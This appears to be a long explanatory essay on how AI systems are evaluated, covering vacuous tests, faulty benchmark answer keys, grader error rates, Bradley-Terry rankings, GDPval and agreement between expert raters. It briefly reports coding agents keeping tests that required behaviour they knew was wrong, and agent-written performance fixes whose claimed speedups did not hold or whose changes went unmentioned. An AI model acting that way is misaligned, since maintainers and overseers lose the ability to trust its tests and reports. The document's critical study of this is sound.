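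A cruder version of the experiment replaces the body of every function with a stub that does nothing useful. Any test that still passes is vacuous, since it can't distinguish the working program from an empty one. Of the tests written by people, 10.7% were vacuous, compared with 8.1% for Codex, 12.3% for Cursor and 13.5% for Claude Code. On average, the agents did no better or worse than people.

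SWE-bench and its successors take their tests from open-source projects much like these, though these particular tests were not from a benchmark. A suite with AI-written tests would have a further problem. Pasternak and colleagues examined the agent's reasoning in 675 Codex runs, and in 11% of them the agent kept tests with incorrect expected answers. Sometimes it had recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong but still wrote a test that required it.

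### Wrong answer keys

Researchers have also audited suites of questions and answers. Gema and colleagues re-annotated questions from MMLU to create MMLU-Redux, and other researchers are still finding mistakes in the original. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) quotes a question that asks for a *biotic* (living) factor that could affect a population's growth. The options include a sudden reduction in animal food, but the answer key lists the destruction of the ozone layer as correct.

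Mistakes spread when one benchmark borrows from another. GSM-MC, the multiple-choice version of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, inherited its wrong answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes one problem whose correct answer, 240, is not among the options. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a more systematic error, in which many answer keys were calculated as if percentage growth or depreciation were linear.

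Harder questions have made this worse, because fewer people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could confirm only 668 of them as published, revised 1,143 (46%) and left 689 as uncertain. A revision might correct only the notation or the worked solution, so the revised questions didn't necessarily all have wrong answers. Still, eight models scored an average of 7–10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30–40 points higher on the questions whose text or answer had contained an error.

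In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated why models that physicists found very capable still scored badly on physics suites. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 502 questions from four suites, and the suites' own graders rejected its answers to 250. Physicists reviewed every rejection and attributed 143 to a faulty question or reference answer and 95 to a grader that failed to recognise a correct answer. The model was wrong on the other 12.

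School algebra is enough to show that some of the rejected answers were correct. The model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the grader marked it wrong because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Another question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or speed. A question from Humanity's Last Exam asked for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but its key was −√2. The model correctly answered 2 − √2.

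The finding that 95% of the rejections were unjustified is striking, but it depends on which answers the physicists reviewed. They didn't look at the 252 accepted answers, so the audit could find false failures and not false passes. This also affects the corrected scores. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed 86 faulty questions out of 202. All 86 were questions that the grader had marked wrong, and removing them could by itself have raised the score to about 82%. The correction is therefore only as good as the physicists' reasons for removing each question. (Where two of them reviewed the same question, they disagreed about the cause 29% of the time, though mostly about whether to blame the question or the grader.)

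Their work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter, avoids this problem because specialists examined every question, whatever the model had answered. They found faults in 30 questions and repaired all but one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which is more convincing evidence that the old score was too low.

### What the errors do to a score

Suppose a system does acceptable work on a fraction p of tasks. The grader passes a fraction a of the unacceptable work and fails a fraction b of the acceptable work. Then

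observed pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The two terms are the good work and the bad work that pass, in that order. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a system whose true success rate is 60% gets 54 points from good work and 8 from bad, for a score of 62%. A system whose true rate is 70% scores 69%. Both scores are within two points of the true rates because the errors nearly cancel, but the gap between the systems shrinks from ten points to seven.

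Rearranging the formula gives a + p(1 − a − b), which shows why. A useless system scores 20%, a perfect one scores 90%, and the measured difference between any two systems is 0.7 times the real one. Detecting this smaller difference takes about twice as many tasks. The cancellation is a coincidence of these particular success rates. A system that truly succeeds 20% of the time would score 34%, and one that truly succeeds 95% of the time would score 86.5%.

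Audits tend to report the share of passes or the share of failures that were undeserved, and rarely measure a or b directly. Both shares depend on how good the system is. In 1,000 attempts, the 60% system has 380 failures, of which 60, or 16%, are good work. A 90% system facing the same grader has 170 failures, of which 90, or 53%, are good work. The better system makes fewer real mistakes, so wrongly failed work makes up a larger share of its failures. This probably partly explains why audits of the strongest models find so many unjustified failures.

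The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate for every system. Equal error rates would narrow the gaps between scores without changing the order of the systems, which would fit Hardt's argument that benchmarks are good for ranking. Contamination makes the rates differ. Suppose two systems both truly succeed 70% of the time, but one has memorized enough function names to reduce its false failure rate from 10% to 2%. It scores 74.6% and the other scores 69%. In practice, corrections do change the order. The stronger tests from SWE-ABS changed the rank of all 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, and counting every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would move 28 of them, by up to ten places.

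### METR's 27 issues

METR's finding on SWE-bench Verified appears to conflict with OpenAI's. As a side check in a larger study of patches that pass the tests, METR had maintainers review 31 AI-written patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues. The maintainers considered a rejected patch valid on only one issue (3.7%), whereas OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited.

The two samples differ in ways that could explain most of this. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those are the most likely to have overly strict tests. METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check, and were not a random sample. The study used agents from 2024 and 2025, which made more real mistakes. If those agents truly succeeded 40% of the time, a grader with the error rates above would fail 520 of 1,000 attempts, and only 40 of those (8%) would be good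 work. That predicts about two cases in 27, and METR found one. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as about 19%.

They also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether the tests had rejected a patch worth merging. A patch can fix the bug and still be too untidy to merge, so METR's figure is compatible with a false-failure rate of 10%. The figure is also a poor guide to stronger systems. The 30 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified solved, on average, 88% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges did not flag and 31% of the tasks they flagged. Nearly two thirds of the entries' failures were on flagged tasks.

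## How do experts turn a judgement into a score?

METR's maintainers and OpenAI's engineers got very different error rates for the same suite, partly because they answered different questions. The form of the question generally affects expert scores. A lawyer whose opinion of two contract summaries stays the same can still rank either one higher, depending on what kind of score the lawyer is asked to give.

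Suppose one summary of the factory contract is clear and well laid out but leaves out clause 31, under which the supplier isn't liable for loss of data. The other summary is complete and accurate but has dense legal language and nine small faults, such as undefined terms.

### Five ways to record an opinion

The simplest score is a verdict. The lawyer reads the director's request, the contract and one summary, and decides whether the summary could go to the director as it stands. The people running the evaluation hide who or what wrote the summary and, ideally, other reviewers' verdicts. Here the lawyer would probably accept the complete summary and reject the clear one. A verdict is easy to act on, and a set of them gives a pass rate, but a verdict doesn't show by how much a summary passed or failed. A summary missing one sentence can get the same rejection as a summary of the wrong contract.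 Reviewers also have different standards. A lawyer who doubts that the director will get through the complete summary's dense prose might reject both.

A rating scale records some of how much better one summary is than the other. The lawyer sees the same material and gives each summary a mark, say out of five. Both might get 3, one because of a dangerous omission and the other because of bad writing, and the marks alone wouldn't show which was which. Averaging the marks also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, which is doubtful if 1 and 2 both mean "unusable".

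Raters may also use only part of the scale. Experts rated the quality of each task in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a suite of professional tasks from OpenAI, out of five. The middle half of the 220 public tasks scored between 4.3 and 4.7. Some of these high scores are deserved, because reviewers had sent tasks back for revision until they were good. But the narrow range leaves little room to distinguish a good task from an excellent one.

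In a pairwise comparison, the lawyer sees both summaries without labels and picks the better one, or calls it a tie. Nobody has to decide what a score of 3 means, so a strict lawyer and a lenient one can easily agree. Careful evaluators also shuffle the order of the summaries, in case readers favour one position. The result doesn't show how large the difference was or whether either summary was usable. It also doesn't show how the lawyer weighed clarity against completeness, and another lawyer with the same opinion of each summary might weigh them differently.

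Error marking keeps the most detail. The lawyer marks each fault in a summary as minor, major or critical, and a program adds up the penalties. The method is best known from translation. With penalties of 1, 5 and 25 points, the clear summary loses 25 for its one critical omission and the complete one loses 9 for its nine minor faults. A developer can see from the marked-up text what to fix. The total is less informative, since a summary with 25 clumsy phrases would lose as many points as one with the missing clause. The total is also sensitive to the labels. If the lawyer calls the omission major instead of critical, the clear summary loses only 5 points and scores higher than the complete one.

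The lawyer can also estimate how long it would take to make each summary fit to send. The clear one needs another sentence, which might take five minutes, while the complete one needs a rewrite that might take 40. By this measure, the summary that the lawyer rejected scores much better. An employer can compare these times with the time needed to write a summary from scratch, and see whether the AI system helped at all. But the estimates may be far off, and they leave out both the harm done if nobody makes the repair and the time spent finding the fault. The lawyer has to read the contract to notice that clause 31 is missing, which takes about as long however good the summary is.

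The right choice depends on what happens to the work next. The verdict matters most if the summary goes straight to the director, but repair time is more useful if a lawyer will edit it anyway.

### From comparisons to a ranking

Pairwise comparisons need an extra step, because each result belongs to two systems at once. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every system a positive number s, its strength, and assumes that

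P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose experts compare the work of systems A and B 100 times and prefer A's 60 times. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so we can set B's to 1. A's strength, s_A, then satisfies s_A/(s_A + 1) = 0.6, so s_A = 1.5. With only 100 comparisons, A's true win rate could plausibly be between 50% and 69%, which corresponds to a strength of about 1.0 to 2.2.

Now suppose B beats a third system, C, in 75 comparisons out of 100. C's strength is then 1/3, and the model predicts that A would beat C 1.5/(1.5 + 1/3) = 82% of the time, even though no expert has compared them. This is useful when there are many systems, because fifty systems make 1,225 pairs and experts would have to compare each pair many times. A program searches for the strengths that make the existing results most likely. At the best fit, each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual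 number.

Leaderboards often publish strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where a tenfold difference in strength is 400 points. On this scale, A would be 70 points above B.

These strengths are meaningful only relative to those of the other competitors. Multiplying every strength by ten would leave all the predictions unchanged, so A's 1.5 means only that A is one and a half times as strong as B. Win rates also depend on the competitors. A wins 71% of the time on average against B and C. If a new system with a strength of 3 replaces C, A beats it only a third of the time and A's average falls to 47%, even though the quality of A's work hasn't changed.

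All the systems in a comparison may also be bad. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that human raters preferred GPT-5.4's slide presentations to GPT-5.2's 68% of the time. That makes the newer model about 2.1 times as strong, but a consultant can't tell from this whether either model's slides are good enough to show a client.

The model also assumes that one number is enough to describe each system's strength. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 times in 100, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Judges could produce such a circle by focusing on layout in one comparison and accuracy in the next.

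### GDPval's tasks and graders

GDPval avoids the problem of a changing field of opponents by comparing every AI system with the same opponent, a human professional. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of tasks could be done on a computer. Only four occupations qualified in retail trade, so there are 44 in all, including lawyers, nurses, concierges and private detectives. Each occupation has 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation.

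The task writers had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task has a request based on real work, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work, called the deliverable. Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average.

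In an example from Patwardhan and colleagues' *GDPval* poster (2026), a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a branded PDF that colleagues can follow when booking accommodation for new members.

OpenAI recruited additional professionals from the same occupations to grade the public tasks. A grader sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and justifies the ranking in writing. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders class the AI system's work as better than, as good as, or worse than the professional's. The task writers also drew up detailed scoring rubrics to make grading more consistent. Graders still rank by overall judgement, often considering structure, style and appearance as well as correctness.

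The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed the models' names from filenames but didn't edit the files' contents, because that would have altered the work being graded. OpenAI's own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised a model's work could have marked it up or down for that reason.

This kind of grading is expensive. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so scoring one model took about 2,000 hours of expert work, or about a working year for one person. A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues note that people this experienced usually earn more than the median.

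### Results since 2025

In the first results, from September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Graders therefore preferred the professional's work slightly more than half the time. (The paper also describes models as matching or beating the professionals in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that figure. OpenAI's launch page has "just under half".) Claude did especially well on appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy.

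Scores then rose quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of comparisons "according to expert human judges". The 2026 poster gives about 74% for the top model, which matches the 74.1% OpenAI lists for GPT-5.2 Pro. That is the most recent score OpenAI has clearly attributed to experts.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported higher scores without stating who had compared the work: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If experts graded the work as before, the share of comparisons lost by the best model fell from 52% to 15% in seven months.

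OpenAI's later announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, has no GDPval win rate in its table of results, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the GPT-6 Astra announcement didn't include one either. The firmest expert evidence is therefore about a year old and provides little direct information about current models.

The GPT-5.6 table does include GDPval-AA, a different measure with a similar name. Artificial Analysis runs models on the 220 public tasks but uses AI judges to compare their work. The first version used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a "judge panel" for version 2.1.

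GDPval-AA scores are Elo ratings, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the late-2026 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model. This figure isn't comparable to GPT-5.5's 84.9%, which comes from comparisons with professionals. The next two models have 1,857 and 1,856 points, with margins of error of about 25 points, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance.

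### What a win rate leaves out

A model can score above 50% on wins or ties without being better than the professionals. If 10% of comparisons are ties, two equally good competitors each score 55% on wins or ties and 45% on wins alone. Epoch AI's GDPval page shows wins alone by default and offers wins or ties as an option. The choice of measure matters most for scores near 50% and hardly affects the conclusion at 84.9% unless ties are very common.

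The severity of the losses matters more. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to classify GPT-5's losing work. These experts called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. They rated about 26% as bad and unfit for use, and about half as acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. In 23% of cases, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's work.

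GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic losses made up nearly 2% of all its work. That rate might be tolerable in sales presentations but alarming in nursing care plans. Two models could both win 85% of comparisons, and one could still be unusable because of its mistakes in the other 15%. The follow-up also covered only losses, but work can win despite a serious mistake if the professional's work was worse or the grader didn't notice the mistake.

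The win rate is also a poor substitute for repair time, although OpenAI uses it that way to estimate how much time AI could save. In its simplest scenario, a professional asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task again if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time the professional needs to do the task alone, and w is the win rate. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109, H is 404 and w is 0.39, which gives about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produces a draft 90 times as fast as the professional would, but the two together are only 1.12 times as fast as the professional alone. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the total is 464 minutes, so the professional would save time by not using the model at all.

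This calculation treats every losing draft as worthless, although the experts found about half of them acceptable. If the professional had to redo only the bad and catastrophic ones, the work would take about 185 minutes in total, 2.2 times as fast as working alone. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which could cancel the savings in some occupations. Asking graders how long each draft would take to repair would have given a much better estimate.

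An overall win rate also combines very different kinds of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint files and 14% on plain text. Models did worse on longer tasks. Some losses involved flaws that a user could fix in minutes. For example, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its work, partly by viewing each page as an image, eliminated the squares and raised the win rate by five percentage points.

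The requests were also unusually clear. Graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified, and the model had to respond only once, without asking a client questions or receiving feedback. In a separate experiment, OpenAI shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

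One way to test whether the scores matter in practice is to see if people use a model more for the kinds of work on which it has improved. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that larger gains on GDPval were associated with faster growth in businesses' use of its most capable models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 types of department, which would mean that GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7, so this is weak evidence that a higher win rate makes a model more useful at work.

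## How reliable are expert judgements?

Three professionals graded each attempt at a GDPval task, and they often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues report average agreement of 70.8% between two graders of the same work. If one grader preferred either the model's or the professional's work and the other called a tie, that counted as half an agreement. How good 70.8% is depends on how often the graders would have agreed by chance.

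### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict, and it can be high even if neither has looked at the work. Two reviewers who each accept 80% of items at random will both accept 64% and both reject 4%, so they will agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

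Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If the two reviewers agree on 74% of items, then κ = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

Agreement between the two reviewers is poor. Out of 100 items, both accept 67, both reject 7, and they split on 26. Each reviewer rejects 20 items, but the other also rejects only 7 of those, and chance alone would have produced 4. A developer would therefore learn little from either reviewer about which work is bad.

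For GDPval, chance agreement is at least 50% whatever the mix of wins, ties and losses, so 70.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't calculate kappa because their graders' scores are ordered, with a tie between a win and a loss. That isn't a strong reason, because some versions of kappa are designed for ordered scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also works for ordered scores and can handle more than two raters.

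Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item has the same correct label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a language model's labels on 25 records of AI systems doing research. They agreed 92.6% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.067. Almost all the labels were correct, so the experts would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance. The low kappa therefore doesn't show that they were careless. High raw agreement on such a sample also doesn't show that they would have recognised a wrong label, so a sample with more errors would have been a better test.

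Some ways of counting agreement also make it look much stronger than it is. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three biomedical experts answered multiple-choice questions about 24 research papers. At least two of the three agreed on 92% of the questions, but alpha was 0.34. If each question had three options, at least two of three people guessing at random would agree 78% of the time.

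### How much experts agree

Doctors agree with one another about as much as GDPval's graders do. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians from HealthBench, a suite built by OpenAI. For each verdict, a physician decided whether a reply to a health question met one stated criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the verdicts were positive, chance would give about 65% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.37.

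Borgohain and Mariathas also cite figures from ordinary medical practice that are no better. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on atypia, the borderline cases. In a field trial of the official psychiatric criteria, kappa was 0.28 for diagnoses of major depression.

How much experts agree depends heavily on the question, even when the same people answer. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how well a reply soothed the user, but 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated AI-written analyses of court judgments. They gave identical scores 64% of the time on one criterion and 100% on another. Their scores were within a point of each other at least 89% of the time on every criterion, though that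 is easier when most scores are near the top of the scale.

### Slips and real differences

Two lawyers may disagree about the factory director's contract summary because one of them didn't notice that it omits clause 31. They may also disagree because both noticed the omission, but one thinks the director doesn't need the clause. The first disagreement comes from a mistake, and the second from different views about what makes a summary good. Giving each lawyer the same summary again a month later can help distinguish the two. A lawyer who made a mistake may well change the verdict, but one with a considered view will usually repeat it.

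Averaging several graders' judgements reduces the effect of independent mistakes. Suppose every GDPval comparison had a right answer and graders disagreed only because of such mistakes. Ignoring ties, 70.8% agreement would then mean that each grader was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be wrong about 8% of the time. If graders disagree because their tastes differ, the vote only shows which taste is more common. That may be useful to a company whose customers have similar tastes, but adding more graders won't remove the disagreement.

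Training helps when reviewers interpret the question differently. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of guidelines for human raters in language research, which found that 77% had at least one recurring flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear scale. Clear written rules can produce very high agreement on a narrow question. In *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), two researchers used a codebook to decide whether each of 1,613 pull requests fixed a performance problem, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91.

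People can learn to agree on the wrong answer. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), trainee linguists marked the evaluative language in texts on several subjects. They agreed with one another most on texts about entertainment, but their agreement with a senior researcher on those texts was among the lowest for any subject.

Reviewers also differ in strictness, which training might be expected to fix. On HealthBench, however, differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The physicians mostly differed over particular cases. (Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 82% of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explains as noise. Some of it must be real differences between replies, since some replies met the criterion and others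 didn't. Judging by how often pairs of physicians disagreed, noise of every kind makes up about 60% of the total.)

Missing information was one cause of disagreement between doctors. When a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a disagreement rate from 20% to 39%. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Discussion can't supply details that none of the doctors know, such as a patient's age, so the better remedy is to write fuller cases. Questions on which medicine has no settled answer produced no more disagreement than straightforward ones, perhaps because doctors recognise that they are open.

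Discussion and second looks are more useful when one reviewer has noticed something that another missed. One example is SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries analysed in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, November 2026). Three summarisation experts rated each summary, and their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round to correct their ratings. Some of that increase probably came from fixing mistakes. But reviewers who reconsider a disputed rating can also just move towards their colleagues' ratings, which raises agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

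### Experts and crowds

Five online crowd workers rated the same SummEval summaries on the same four criteria, with an alpha of 0.49. That was slightly higher than the experts' agreement in their first round, so someone looking only at agreement might have concluded that experts weren't worth the money.

Haldar and colleagues compared the crowd's median rating of each summary with the experts'. Alpha was 0.02 for coherence and 0.06 for relevance, so the crowd's ratings were almost no help in predicting the experts'. It was −0.35 for consistency with the article and −0.39 for fluency, both worse than chance. The crowd also gave similar scores on all four criteria, as though each worker had rated only an overall impression, whereas the experts distinguished between how well organised a summary was and whether it was true.

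The negative figures probably overstate how much the crowd and the experts disagreed. The experts' median fluency rating was five out of five for 86% of the summaries, while the crowd's most common rating was four. Alpha is lower when two groups use the scale differently, even if they would rank the summaries similarly. Two AI judges in the same paper had negative alphas for fluency, although their rankings agreed modestly with the experts'. The comparison also treats the experts' ratings as the truth, so it could not have shown that the crowd was better. Still, the near-zero result for coherence is hard to dismiss, and a larger crowd would not have been a substitute for three experts in this kind of work.

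Experts and the public can also want different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other educated readers compared passages by human writers with AI imitations. When the AI had only instructions and examples, the trained readers preferred the human writing by odds of about eight to one, while the general readers preferred the AI's writing. A publisher might reasonably care more about the general readers' preferences, and a literary prize jury about those of the trained readers.

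The experts' preference depended on the kind of AI. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that both experts and general readers preferred the AI's writing once the AI had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on an author's books. The gap between the two groups on writing quality fell from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The suggested explanation is that fine-tuning removed the clichés and overly ornamental language that experts had used to recognise AI text. If so, the experts had noticed real faults that the general readers missed, but their earlier verdicts were weak evidence about a system without those faults.

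### What else affects the verdict

Longer work tends to win comparisons. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, human annotators comparing Hindi responses for relevance chose the longer one 85.6% of the time. They may have been biased towards length, or the longer responses may have been better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs deliberately made better or worse, and about 66% of their above-chance success in choosing the better output was associated with its length. Since the better outputs were generally longer, the annotators may have been rewarding length, quality or both. Including some long, bad outputs and some short, good ones would help to separate the effects of length and quality.

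The order in which reviewers see material also matters. Code-review tools usually list changed files alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, planted two types of defect in files and varied which file came first. For one type, the odds that a reviewer found the defect were 64% lower when its file came last. If reviewers found it half the time in the first file, they would find it about a quarter of the time in the last. The order made no difference for the other type.

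The effect is much harder to see in ordinary projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and checked which files were later involved in a bug fix. The share of files involved in one rose only from 56.7% for those listed first to 61.5% for those listed thirtieth. Alphabetical order also groups files by folder, so the rise may reflect different kinds of code rather than position. Shuffling the order for each reviewer takes almost no effort and prevents any one file from always getting the least attention.

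Knowing who did the work can have a much larger effect. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name. The Peer Review Congress lists 101 to 110 reports for each of these versions, so differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

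Labels that identify AI work have a similar effect. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged which of two stories better matched a literary style. They chose the AI's story 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped. Labels may also affect code review. Qi and colleagues describe an example from the crewAI project, where the coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines of code. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed the same deletion, and a colleague approved it within seven minutes. This is only one case, and the maintainers may never have read Devin's version.

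Expectations can influence people's opinions of a system even after they have used it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 162 people recruited online, who were users rather than experts. Each worked with one of six language models after reading a page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before starting, people who had read the flattering description rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap was smaller after three tasks but had not disappeared.

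The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people were actually using. The quality of the work did not predict how much people's ratings changed, but whether the model had met their expectations did, as did whether they had become more confident in working with it. The link with expectations is close to circular, since someone who says a model was better than expected will naturally raise its rating.

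Morabito and colleagues argue that the preference data behind public leaderboards may have the same problem. Their experiment doesn't support going that far, because each participant used one model and rated it in general, whereas a blind comparison shows two pieces of work without the models' names. The experiment gives more reason to doubt customer surveys and staff trials, in which participants know which product they are using and have usually heard the sales pitch.

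### Performance fixes that reviewers approved

Even an impartial expert can't see some properties of good work, such as the speed of code, by reading it. Qi and colleagues studied pull requests in which coding agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful, and reran 30 fixes that projects had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered a smaller one, and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse.

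A reviewer typically had the agent's description, the changed lines and sometimes a timing that the agent reported. In one example, Devin said it had cut a calendar calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. It also added a test that failed if the calculation took more than two seconds. One maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, and another approved the change. The project merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened, and nobody reported timing the calculation again.

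The tests often could not show whether a fix had made the code faster. Of the 28 merged fixes whose tests could run on the old code, 17 had tests that the old code also passed. One test in the wider collection allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken 0.041 milliseconds before the fix.

Qi and colleagues measured the improvement by building the software as it was before and after each fix and running the same operation on both versions. They used three sizes of input, with 12 runs per size, and alternated between versions so that changes in the computer's conditions affected both equally. A fix counted as an improvement only if it reduced typical resource use by at least 5% and the difference was statistically significant. Such care is necessary because even the order in which a program's parts are linked can change its speed enough to turn an apparent gain into a loss, and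 no reviewer could see this effect by reading the code.

Running the code also revealed other faults. One fix, to the Java library java-util, used a new method to look up entries in a table. The new method was 4.8 times as fast as the old one with 600 entries but 9% slower with four, the number in the fix's own test. It also failed to find an entry if the entries had been added in descending order. In all, 14 of the 30 fixes changed what the software did in ways that their descriptions didn't mention.

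Qi and colleagues chose the 30 fixes because they could run them in isolation, rather than sampling at random. This favoured small fixes whose gains disappear easily, so the failure rate among all merged fixes could well be lower. Merging also doesn't always involve expert judgement. Of 306 fixes that people merged after their own agents had written them, 209 were merged within an hour, nearly all without any written comment. One owner took four minutes to merge a 19-line fix that was supposed to reuse stored data but never stored it. A careful reader could have caught that without running anything. The study is therefore stronger evidence that merging is an unreliable sign that a fix works than that attentive reviewers are wrong 30% of the time.

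### When to trust an expert

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

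The same expert may meet these conditions for one question and not for another. A maintainer soon finds out that confusing code is hard to change, but may never learn that an approved fix saved no time. A lawyer can see at once when a client doesn't understand a summary, but the consequences of leaving out clause 31 appear only if the factory loses data, which may happen years later or never.

An evaluation can give lawyers the feedback they lack. Its organisers could remove an important clause from ten good summaries, mix these with 90 others, and afterwards tell each lawyer which faults they had missed. Mutation testing checks software tests in much the same way, by planting faults in code. The exercise would train the lawyers and measure how often they accept a faulty summary. If a lawyer accepted three of the ten, they would have missed 30% of the planted faults, and the director could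 use that figure to decide whether to pay for a second reader.

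## Does code that passes its tests satisfy expert reviewers?

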